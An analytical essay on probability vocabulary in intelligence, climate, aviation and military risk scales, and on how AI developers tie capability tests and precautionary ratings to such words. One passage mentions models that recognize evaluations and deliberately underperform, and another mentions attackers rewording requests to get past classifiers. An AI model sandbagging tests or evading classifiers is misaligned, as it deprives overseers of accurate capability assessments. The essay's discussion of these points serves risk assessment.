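Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", resisted the scheme. One accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". The poets also argued that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully writers chose their words, and Kent conceded this, though he deplored it. He gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey by Wark, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence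 Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a CIA article.

### The official scales

American intelligence analysts now have an official version of Kent's chart. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203, requires them to choose from seven levels of likelihood, each with a percentage band. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, issued the directive.

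British analysts use a seven-level Probability Yardstick, which appears in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). It has gaps of about five percentage points between most of its bands, so an analyst with 78% in mind must choose between "likely", which ends at about 75%, and "highly likely", which starts at about 80%. The yardstick defines "realistic possibility" as 40% to just under 50%.

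The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has used two versions of its likelihood scale. For the 2007 report, the IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* gave the terms separate bands, with "likely" at 66 to 90%. For the next report, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) extended "likely" to 100%, so anything "very likely" is also "likely".

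The table gives the nearest equivalent in brackets where a scale uses a different term.

| Scale | "Very unlikely" | "Unlikely" | "Likely" | "Almost certain" | Lowest level on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent, 1964 | 2–12% ("almost certainly not") | 20–40% | 63–87% | 87–99% | 2–12% |
| ODNI, ICD 203 | 5–20% | 20–45% | 55–80% | 95–99% | 1–5% ("almost no chance" or "remote") |
| UK Government, yardstick | About 10–20% ("highly unlikely") | About 25–35% | About 55–75% | About 95% to under 100% | Above 0 to about 5% ("remote chance") |
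| IPCC, 2007 | 1–10% | 10–33% | 66–90% | Above 99% ("virtually certain") | Under 1% ("exceptionally unlikely") |
| Mastrandrea and colleagues, 2010 | 0–10% | 0–33% | 66–100% | 99–100% ("virtually certain") | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") |

Only probabilities from 66% to 75% are "likely" on all five scales. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to American and British analysts, but "about as likely as not" to an IPCC author. An event with a 90% chance is "almost certain" on Kent's chart but "very likely" under ICD 203.

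The differences at the low end matter more for catastrophic risks. An American analyst can call a chance of 1 in 6 "very unlikely", and an IPCC author following the 2010 guidance can use the same words for 1 in a million. If a developer uses the phrase without a scale, readers can't tell which of these chances is closer to what the developer means. Statements that contain "likely" can also sound more reassuring than they are. If a safeguard is "likely" to work in the sense of ICD 203, the chance that it fails is between 20% and 45%.

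All three organizations distinguish likelihood from confidence, which reflects how good the evidence is. Suppose two analysts both put the chance of an accident at 5%, but the first has decades of accident records and the second has only two small experiments. They would use the same likelihood word, but the second analyst might revise the estimate to 30% after a third experiment. British analysts therefore add a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence. American analysts are not allowed to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could mistake "high confidence" for high probability. AI developers are usually in a position closer to the second analyst's, because most of the harms they worry about have never happened.

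Official definitions don't guarantee consistent use either. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, cites earlier criticism that IPCC authors applied their framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remained unclear.

### How readers understand the words

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the largest test of the IPCC's terms, which collected almost 11,000 valid responses across 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, they estimated the probability that the authors meant, with a lower and an upper bound. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group saw the sentences as published and could consult the IPCC's table of definitions.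 The other also saw the numerical range beside each term, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)".

In every sample, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that readers understood the terms correctly 27% of the time with the table and 40% of the time with the numbers in the sentence. The numbers helped most with the most extreme terms, doubling the rate of correct readings, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. For "very unlikely", the rate rose from about 16% to about 32%.

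Surprisingly, most readers still gave estimates outside a range printed in front of them. Budescu told Verma and colleagues that this may be because people mixed in their own views of how probable the events were. Someone who doubts that heatwaves will become more frequent may answer 60% even after reading that the authors mean more than 90%.

Budescu also blames the IPCC's bands, which he considers much too narrow and extreme for "very unlikely" and "very likely". His group based new bands on how American participants said they used the words in daily life, then applied them to the British and Australian answers. About 40% of the answers fitted the new bands, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. That is a good reason to change the scale if the aim is to match ordinary usage. But the new bands fit better partly because they are wider at the ends, so a reader who understands "very unlikely" correctly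 would learn less from it, which is a serious drawback when the dispute is over small probabilities of very large harms.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with the American intelligence scale, whose bands don't overlap. Their 924 participants were members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats. Participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports and gave a minimum, maximum and best estimate of the probability the writers meant. The researchers then measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official band. For example, if a participant takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15% and the official band is 5 to 20%, the ranges share 10 points of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

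| Format | Average overlap with the official band | Best estimates inside the official band |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to the table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Words with the range in a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. Fewer than half of the participants who had a link or a pop-up ever used it, although the researchers had pointed it out. Wintle and colleagues note that people in Budescu's multinational survey opened the table only about one time in eight. A developer that defines its likelihood words in an appendix should therefore expect most readers to rely on their own definitions.

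Participants who saw a range in brackets could simply copy it, so their result mainly shows that most people accept a writer's definition when they see it. Even so, nearly one in five of their best estimates fell outside the range given in the same sentence. The experiment measured only what people thought the words meant, not whether they made better decisions. The participants were also research volunteers, while the readers of a safety report include regulators and executives. Those readers may do better, since more numerate participants kept closer to the official bands, but the correlation with numeracy was modest (0.25).

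The subject of a report also seems to affect how readers interpret these words. In an earlier study by Budescu's group, also using IPCC sentences, readers' best estimates averaged 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely". Wintle's participants, reading about intelligence, gave 29% and 73%. The studies differed in too many ways to isolate the cause, but a developer can't assume that results from climate reports or intelligence reports will apply to AI.

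In the experiments by both Wintle's and Budescu's groups, readers' estimates for extreme terms shifted towards the middle of the probability scale. Wintle's participants also disagreed more about negative terms than about positive ones. Their best estimates had a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", against 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Developers mostly need the negative terms when they describe catastrophic risks.

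### When the outcome is severe

Readers interpret the same likelihood word differently depending on the event it describes. *Lost in Translation?*, a paper on how people understand the IPCC's terms, reports that Weber and Hilton (1990) and Harris and Corner (2011) found that people read the same expression as a higher probability when the outcome is very negative than when it is more neutral. "Unlikely" would thus suggest a higher probability in a sentence about thousands of deaths than in one about a delayed product.

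Reading the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is worse undermines the separation of likelihood from severity that risk analysts rely on. Suppose a developer rates two events "unlikely", meaning 20% for both, but a reader takes the word to mean 20% for the minor event and 30% for the disaster. If the reader then combines likelihood with severity, as a risk matrix requires, the disaster's severity counts twice, once in the raised likelihood and again in the severity rating.

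Other evidence suggests that readers can err in the opposite direction. After an experiment with undergraduate science students, Patt and Schrag warned in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003) that the IPCC's fixed vocabulary could lead people to underestimate the probability of high-magnitude outcomes. Readers who expect forecasters to exaggerate when the stakes are high could discount a strong word, even though a forecaster who follows a fixed scale has not exaggerated.

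Readers also take into account how often such events normally happen. Because disasters are rare, readers should take a term to mean a lower probability, though the severity of a disaster should have the opposite effect. There is no record of AI-enabled pandemics, so two readers may start from very different assumptions about how common they are. Given the experiments, the severity of an outcome will likely distort how people read a developer's words, but the direction is unclear. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors that readers make such adjustments but didn't say how to prevent them. Using numbers only partly solves the problem, because people also judge the same numerical chance, such as 1 in 1,000, as larger when it concerns a potential catastrophe.

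Likelihood words also suggest what to do. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told it had "some possibility" of working as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A control group had assigned both phrases the same probability. Positive phrases direct attention to reasons something might happen, and negative phrases to reasons it might not. Kent had noticed this problem with important events that have a 30% chance. His chart allows "improbable" for such events, but he thought the word would sound far more dismissive than the writer intended.

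A developer can therefore describe the same estimate in negative terms ("a catastrophe is very unlikely") or positive ones ("there is a small chance of a catastrophe"), and should expect readers to react differently. The choice may also affect how solid the evidence appears. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* recommends positive terms because the IPCC's negative ones can make readers think scientists disagree or lack evidence.

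Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers convey the probability more clearly. This favours numbers in safety reports, which have to inform people who may disagree with the developer about what to do. The study also found that forecasters who gave an event a low probability kept more credibility with a number if the event happened, but with words if it did not. Developers may therefore have an incentive to use words, since a company that calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" presumably expects it not to happen.

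### The case for words, and for printing both

The analysts Kent called poets were right that numbers can mislead too. If a developer puts the chance of a successful attack at 3.7%, readers may think the figure was measured, when it may only be an average of several experts' guesses. The UK Government uses words for this reason, explaining that most intelligence judgements aren't based on quantitative data. Words are also easier to read, and Budescu reports that people overwhelmingly prefer them for communicating uncertainty.

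A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, considers the American scale "restrictive and cumbersome". The writer says analysts often give their best insights in an email or a phone call, which leaves no time for a seven-point scale. The writer has also sat through debates about whether something was likely or very likely, when the customer only needed to know that it was likely.

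That complaint is fair if the customer would act the same way at 70% and 90%. But judging this requires knowing the customer's decision, and a developer that publishes a report for everyone does not know it. The worry about false precision also does not rule out all numbers. ICD 203 defines "likely" as 55 to 80%, so giving that range is no more precise than using the word, but it shows readers how vague the word is.

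From 2004 to 2011, analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit put figures such as "1/10" after their likelihood words. Staff were reluctant at first, partly because percentages might look like scientific measurements. According to the unit's own account, summarized by Wintle and colleagues, they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgements behind them. The trial had no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments, but it shows that working analysts can adopt the practice.

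Budescu recommends that the IPCC always print a numerical range beside each probability word, and that authors narrow the range when they know more. If "likely" normally meant 60 to 85%, an author with better evidence could write "likely (65–75%)". Readers then get a readable sentence and can judge from the range how much the author knows. Among the tested formats, this combination has the best support, across many languages and two scales.

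### Below one in a hundred

Printing the official band beside the word doesn't help when the band is too wide. The lowest level of the American scale covers 1 to 5%, and an analyst who considers something much less probable has no lower term to use. The lowest British level runs from just above zero to about 5%, so a chance of 1 in 100 and a chance of 1 in 100,000 are both a "remote chance", although one is a thousand times the other. If the event would kill a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths at the first probability and 10 at the second. The IPCC's lowest level, "exceptionally unlikely", is narrower but still covers everything below 1%.

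This matters little for most intelligence questions. Someone deciding whether to evacuate an embassy may make the same choice whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. But arguments about catastrophic risk often concern probabilities in this range, because even a small probability can justify a large expense if the possible harm is severe enough.

British officials already use much smaller probabilities when they decide which dangers to include in the national security risk assessment. They generally require evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event will occur in the next year, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). This threshold is 5,000 times smaller than the top of the yardstick's lowest band. An official who knew only that an event had a "remote chance" of occurring couldn't tell whether it belonged in the assessment.

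The threshold also includes a time period, which developers' likelihood words often lack. If an event has a 1 in 100 chance each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. On the American scale, the one-year chance is "remote" and the 30-year chance is "unlikely". At 1 in 100,000 a year, the 30-year chance is still only about 0.03%.

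More words for small probabilities would probably not solve the problem. Wintle and colleagues suggest that some words may need to be reserved for the most extreme intervals, such as 0 to 1%, but they warn that readers may struggle to remember more than seven levels. Their participants already took "almost no chance" to mean a higher probability than its official band. Surgeons have a similar difficulty with rare complications, and lay people who tried to put ten different surgical risks into words could not find enough expressions to tell them apart.

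Ranges bounded by powers of ten work better here. "Very unlikely (between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year)" is readable, and nobody would mistake it for an exact measurement. A developer that can't narrow its estimate that much could write "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 per year". Readers would then see that the developer's evidence leaves the risk uncertain by a factor of a thousand, which they couldn't tell from the word "remote".

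## How a rating is tied to evidence

Readers who see a numeric range beside "very unlikely" know what the writer means by the term, but not what evidence led the writer to choose it. Two assessors who share a vocabulary can still choose different words for the same danger. To agree, they also need an anchor, which determines when a word applies. An anchor can be a numeric band, a record of past events or a comparison with a baseline.

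### What each kind of anchor needs

A numeric band, such as 20 to 45% for "unlikely", only helps an assessor who has a probability to compare with it. The assessor must specify the event and the period, then estimate the probability from past frequencies, a model of how the event could happen, or expert judgment. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), estimates in fields such as nuclear engineering often rest on how frequently components have failed, whereas numbers for frontier AI often come from consulting experts. Two developers who consult different experts may therefore choose different bands, with no data to show which is right. Forecasters can normally check whether events they gave a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, but they can't do this for catastrophes that have never happened.

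A rating based on an observed record describes what has already happened, so "frequent" means that an event "has occurred frequently". Such a rating requires past events similar to the one being rated, honest reporting of them, and a count of the occasions on which they could have occurred. An airline that has logged 3 engine failures in 300,000 flights can estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 flights. It could not estimate this rate if it knew only the number of failures.

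A comparison ties a phrase to a baseline, as in "significantly more likely than without the model". This suits AI better because it doesn't require a past catastrophe. Researchers can give one group of people the model and another group the baseline tools, then count how many in each group complete a task. They need a fixed baseline, a task that fairly substitutes for the real harm, and agreement on how large a difference is significant. Some developers use baselines that change over time. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Amazon asks whether a model gives material uplift beyond other public research or existing tools, and that Microsoft compares a model with what is currently available, including open-weight models.

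Comparisons also do not establish the absolute level of risk. If a model doubles attackers' chance of success, evaluators cannot calculate the new chance without knowing the original one.

### Words defined by past events

The most familiar scale of this kind is the aviation example in the safety manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2023) explains how to use it. Most of the scale's levels combine a forecast of how often an event will occur with a record of how often it has occurred.

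| Word | Forecast | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to occur many times | Has occurred frequently |
| Occasional | Likely to occur sometimes | Has occurred infrequently |
| Remote | Unlikely to occur, but possible | Has occurred rarely |
| Improbable | Very unlikely to occur | Not known to have occurred |
| Extremely improbable | Almost inconceivable | None given |

An assessor starts from a hazard, such as a contaminated runway, and a possible consequence, such as an aircraft running off the end. ICAO suggests asking whether similar events have happened before, whether other equipment of the same type might have the same problem, how many staff follow the procedure, and how much of the time the equipment is in use. The last two questions matter because a record of past events means little without a measure of exposure.

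ICAO's table gives no counts for "frequently", "infrequently" or "rarely", so ICAO expects organizations to adapt it. In one of its examples, an operator's middle level, "possible", covers an event that happens about once a week, or once in 10,000 flights, and that has happened several times at that operator. Two assessors with the same logbook should agree on whether an event fits that definition.

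Other aviation scales use rates alone. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *General aviation policy framework appendix A* defines "almost certain" as at least once a month, "likely" as at least once a year, "unlikely" as once in three years and "rare" as once in four years or more. These rates can be converted into probabilities. If events happen independently at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of at least one within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*). An event expected once a year therefore has a 63% chance of happening in any one year, and an event expected once in three years has a 28% chance. These figures fall within the American intelligence bands for "likely" and "unlikely" respectively. But "rare" covers every chance of 22% per year or less, so it includes both an event expected every four years and one expected every 10,000.

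The same word can also have different meanings. In an ICAO training example, "remote" means about once every ten years, while American intelligence analysts use it for a chance of 1 to 5%.

The US military standard MIL-STD-882E covers weapons, vehicles and other defence systems. Its text, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), defines each likelihood word for a single item and again for a whole fleet, and an optional appendix gives example probabilities. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, lists a September 2023 amendment.

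| Word | Single item | Whole fleet | Example probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to occur often in its life | Continuously experienced | 1 in 10 or more |
| Probable | Several times in its life | Frequently | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Occasional | Likely at some time in its life | Several times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Remote | Unlikely, but possible, in its life | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 |
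| Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it won't happen | Unlikely, but possible | Less than 1 in a million |

A further level, "eliminated", applies only when the hazard no longer exists. Even good training and warnings can't move a hazard to that level.

An event in the "occasional" row can be "likely" during an item's life even though its listed probability is below 1 in 100, because that probability need not cover the whole life. The Department of Defense allows assessors to calculate it per missile firing, flight hour, mile or year. Suppose an "occasional" fault has a 1 in 500 chance of occurring on each mission and an aircraft flies 1,000 missions. The chance of at least one fault in the aircraft's life is 1 − (499/500)^1000, or about 86%.

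AI developers would have to make the same choice of unit. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per conversation is "remote" or "improbable" if the assessor counts conversations. If people hold ten million conversations with the model every day, the failure happens about ten times a day.

The Department of Defense generally prefers measured rates and requires each programme to document its numerical definitions. Where no rates exist, assessors use the verbal descriptions.

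### Harms with no record

ICAO's likelihood scale pairs "very unlikely" with "not known to have occurred", and the only level below that is "almost inconceivable". An assessor who applied the scale literally would give every unprecedented AI catastrophe one of these two lowest ratings, whatever the model could do. The pairing makes some sense in aviation, where an event that hasn't happened in many millions of flights probably is very unlikely.

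A short record without accidents cannot show that a risk is very low. If an accident has a constant yearly chance *p*, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Even if *p* were 63%, three years would pass without an accident about 5% of the time. To rule out a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 by the same 5% standard, assessors would need about 3,000 years without an accident.

An AI model's record also goes out of date quickly. Developers replace their models within months, so a year without incidents mostly reflects systems less capable than the one under assessment. The Frontier Model Forum notes that industries such as aviation focus on unintentional failures, while AI frameworks give more attention to deliberate misuse. Misuse makes the record even less reliable because attackers, unlike metal fatigue, can adapt to safeguards, for example by rewording a request that a classifier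 blocked.

Aviation assessors also have to rate risks with little history behind them. ICAO gives the example of an airline that stored its aircraft for more than six months during the Covid-19 pandemic without following the manufacturer's instructions for long storage, and furloughed many of the staff who tracked maintenance. ICAO infers from the overdue maintenance that the chance of malfunctions on the first flight is "very high", yet rates it "occasional", the second-highest level, and notes that no data support the calculation. It warns more generally that different users may reach opposite ratings of the same risk.

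Under the US military standard, assessors rate software by how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has over the hardware, rather than by past occurrence. The Department of Defense says the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". The categories of control range from software with no effect on safety, the lowest, to software that acts on its own with no possibility of safe intervention, the highest. The result determines how much analysis and testing the software needs, but the Department stresses that it is not an assessment of risk.

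AI capability thresholds work in much the same way, but use a model's abilities in place of the software's degree of control. Under the military guidance, assessors should also treat insufficient evidence about the software as a risk in itself. AI developers have adopted a similar rule, though readers who see only a one-word rating can easily miss it.

### From a test score to a rating

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI runs tests before releasing a model that can be repeated at scale and that measure proxies for the danger. For example, a model's ability to answer questions about failed laboratory procedures might be a proxy for its ability to help with a biological weapon. OpenAI decides in advance which scores indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. It then considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, advice from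 specialists and more expensive tests by outside organizations. OpenAI bases the designation on a "holistic judgment" of all this evidence, including how sound the tests were.

Two assessors with the same test scores should agree on which scores exceed the preset level. They may still reach different ratings, because OpenAI doesn't say how much weight expert opinion has against test results. If a model exceeds the level on two of five tests and three of the five outside experts are unworried, the framework allows either rating. OpenAI's published tiers also don't include the preset scores.

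Leaving the last step to judgment makes sense because a test can contain wrong answers or questions that the model saw in training, and a company that followed the score mechanically would repeat the error in its rating. But people who want a particular result may find reasons for it. ICAO reports that inspectors in aviation have found users who "cooked" the definitions or data to get a rating that required no action. Setting the scores beforehand makes this harder, but only if the company must publicly explain any departure from them.

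METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical developer, includes a test score in the threshold for its cyber tier. A model reaches the tier if it can carry out damaging attacks by itself at a cost comparable to or below that of human experts. METR tests this by whether the model can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The framework sets the required score, but assessors could still disagree about which challenges to include. The 50% is a success rate on tests and has no fixed relation to the probability of a damaging attack.

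### Why low scores and high scores count differently

Some of OpenAI's tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has, because the tests usually measure something necessary for the harm but far from sufficient. For example, if a model can't give a novice correct answers about growing a virus, it probably can't give them enough help to make a weapon. But even with correct answers, the novice would still need materials, equipment and manual skill.

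Invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose assessors think there is a 20% chance that a model is over the threshold. They have a test that 95% of models over the threshold would pass, but 60% of models below it would pass too. If the model fails, the probability that it is over the threshold becomes

(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 3%.

A failure would reassure most people, but a pass raises the probability only to 28%, which leaves the question about as open as before.

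This reasoning assumes that a capable model would pass the test. Testers have to draw out, or elicit, a model's abilities with good prompts, suitable tools and sometimes extra training, and they may do it badly. If weak elicitation means that only 70% of models over the threshold would pass, and the other figures stay the same, a failure lowers the probability to 16% instead of 3%. OpenAI therefore treats the capability found in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, since someone may later find a better prompt or build better software around the same model.

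The two principles are in tension because a developer needs a low score to conclude that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but a low score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. OpenAI adds "appropriate safety margins" to address this, requiring a model to fall well short of the threshold before the company reaches that conclusion. It doesn't specify the size of the margins, so one assessor might accept a score 10 points below the preset level while another might require 30.

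Tests also become less informative as models improve, and a test is saturated once nearly every new model passes it. In the example above, if 90% of models below the threshold passed, a pass would raise the probability only from 20% to 21%. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but the results were also too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

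A low test score would not rule out a capability if the model recognized the test and deliberately did badly. OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control already includes models that can tell, when prompted, that they are being evaluated and that may subtly underperform when instructed to. Testers who suspect deliberate underperformance need evidence besides the score, such as a record of the model's reasoning.

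### Two precautionary ratings from 2025

A developer doesn't have to wait for proof that a model is over the threshold before it adds safeguards. If omitting necessary safeguards would be 50 times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, it should add them whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards before they had proof.

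Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 standard, which combined stronger security for the model's weights with measures against misuse, including classifiers. The threshold for this standard covered models that could significantly help people with basic scientific or technical training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's evidence was that Opus 4 had "clearly superior" results to the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks for such weapons.

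Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the decision as precautionary and provisional. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for every previous model, but it could not clearly do so for Opus 4 without more detailed study. Its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure the model required. Anthropic also acted early to give itself time to test and refine the protections before they became necessary.

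At the same time, Anthropic ruled out ASL-3 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and ASL-4 for Opus 4. Obsolete pointed out that the company's policy at the time didn't publicly define ASL-4. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether the evidence was enough to rule it out, even if Anthropic was right.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, use a terminal and carry out multi-step tasks. In its safety document, *ChatGPT agent*, the company chose to "treat" the system as High in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that this was the first such rating and that the agent appeared riskier than earlier models on certain safety tests. SecureBio, an outside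 organization, also ran biology tests and tried to draw out dangerous answers, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

OpenAI's description of the missing evidence doesn't quite match its own threshold. For a High rating, the Preparedness Framework requires only that novices can create known threats with the model's help. A model that helped a novice make a toxin would meet that threshold even if the novice never used the toxin and caused no severe harm. An assessor who looked for evidence of harm could therefore fail to find it in a model that already qualified as High.

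The rating had practical effects. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reported that the agent would refuse prompts that might be intended to help produce a bioweapon, while other systems flagged suspicious requests for expert review. It quoted an OpenAI employee who believed that a release without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI then used almost the same wording in *GPT-5*, the safety document for its next major model.

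Within weeks, METR used these precautionary ratings as a reference point for rating other models. The biology tier in its example framework covers guidance that "significantly increases the likelihood of success" for non-experts who try to develop, acquire or deploy weapons capable of killing more than 100 people. To make this measurable, METR lists Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had all taken a precautionary approach. Any model with similar scores on proxy tests presumably reaches the tier, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study of how much a model helps novices, indicates otherwise.

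METR's presumption defines "significantly increases" by test scores, which assessors can observe. OpenAI's 2026 tiers don't do this for phrases such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Two assessors with the same scores would usually reach the same rating. But the scores are compared with those of earlier models that their developers couldn't show were safe, and whose danger is unknown. "Significantly increases" has therefore come to mean "scores about as well as models we were unsure about". The presumption is still a reasonable way to decide on safeguards, because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to do without them.

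### Likelihood and confidence

Besides its likelihood scale, the IPCC has a non-numerical confidence scale with five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level based on the quality and consistency of the evidence and how much experts and studies agree.

"We cannot rule it out" merges likelihood and confidence. An assessor with four good studies might conclude that a model has a 40% chance of being over a threshold. Another assessor, judging a different model from only two quick tests, might guess 5% but not be surprised if the true figure were 60%. On the IPCC's scales, the first would write "about as likely as not" with high confidence, and the second "very unlikely" with low confidence. In a safety framework, both would write that they cannot rule out that the model is over the threshold, and both models would get the same rating.

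A developer with good evidence for a 40% chance should expect to need the safeguards permanently. With the 5% guess, it should keep the safeguards for now and pay for better tests, which might well show that the model doesn't need them. OpenAI acknowledges that it has treated models as crossing a threshold "even in the absence of direct evidence" that they had. A reader who sees only "High" can't tell such a model from one with strong evidence that it crossed the threshold.

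Public reactions to ChatGPT agent's High rating differed. Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), presented the rating as a claim about danger, although the article said "might raise". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, took the rating as a sign of caution. Its *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for choosing High "even without definitive evidence of risk" and recommended that other developers do the same.

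Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act. But it often couldn't say whether a model had passed one, and in 2026 it concluded that this uncertainty was a weak argument for action across the industry. A company can justify its own precautions by saying that it isn't sure, but it will have more difficulty persuading competitors to take the same precautions for that reason.

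Developers could avoid much of this confusion by adding a sentence to each precautionary rating, such as "We think it unlikely (20–45%) that this model is over the threshold, but our confidence is low because we have no laboratory results." OpenAI already promises to document the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk might no longer hold. If it also published its estimate and its confidence, readers could tell whether a later change of rating reflected a more dangerous model or better evidence about the same one.

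## How likelihood and severity are combined into one level

Assessors rate a harm's likelihood and severity separately, but they usually need a single rating to make decisions, such as whether to address a "very unlikely" catastrophe before an "almost certain" nuisance. The usual tool for combining the two is a risk matrix, a table with likelihood categories on one side, severity categories on the other and a risk level in each cell. Most users colour the cells. According to JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, green generally means acceptable, yellow means "monitor, reduce if possible" and red means the risk must be reduced.

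Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that analysts use these tables for subjects as different as terrorism, road building and climate change, but found little research that rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) observes that people praise the tables most when little or no data is available. AI developers have little or no data on most of the harms their frameworks cover.

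### The NIST tables, step by step

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out a full procedure in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which covers information system security. Assessors use the same five terms, from Very Low to Very High, at every step. NIST offers its tables as examples that organizations can adapt.

Suppose an AI company worries that a criminal group will steal the weights of its newest model. The assessor first judges how likely the group is to try, given its abilities, aims and choice of targets, and picks High, which means "highly likely". The assessor then judges how likely an attempt is to cause harm, given the company's weaknesses and defences, and picks Low, which means "unlikely". A table combines High and Low into an overall likelihood of Moderate.

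The assessor also rates the impact. A rating of Very High means the event could have several severe or catastrophic effects on the company, on other people or organizations, or on the nation. The assessor then uses the last table to combine overall likelihood and impact into a risk level.

| Impact | Very Low likelihood | Low likelihood | Moderate likelihood | High or Very High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
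| Very High impact | Low | Moderate | High | Very High |
| High impact | Low | Low | Moderate | High |
| Moderate impact | Very Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Low impact | Very Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Very Low impact | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low |

With Moderate likelihood and Very High impact, the theft is a High risk.

The step that merges the two likelihoods is the weakest. NIST gives each word a range of scores out of 100, with Low at 5 to 20, Moderate at 21 to 79 and High at 80 to 95. If these were percentages, a group with a High likelihood of trying and a Low likelihood of then doing harm would have between a 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% and a 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% chance of doing both. That is almost exactly the range for Low, but the table gives Moderate. It also gives Moderate when an attempt is unlikely but almost certain to succeed, although a successful attempt can't be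 more likely than an attempt. NIST's defence is that its likelihoods are scores, which assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgment, and not probabilities in the strict sense. The scores therefore don't have to follow the rules of probability, but then it is hard to say what fact about the world a score of Moderate represents.

NIST also lets organizations replace the table with their own rule, and suggests several. These rules produce different results when applied to the same theft.

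| Rule for merging High (attempt) and Low (harm if attempted) | Overall likelihood | Risk level with Very High impact |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's example table | Moderate | High |
| Take the higher | High | Very High |
| Take the lower | Low | Moderate |
| Count only the attempt | High | Very High |
| Count only the harm if attempted | Low | Moderate |
| Average the two with equal weight | Moderate | High |

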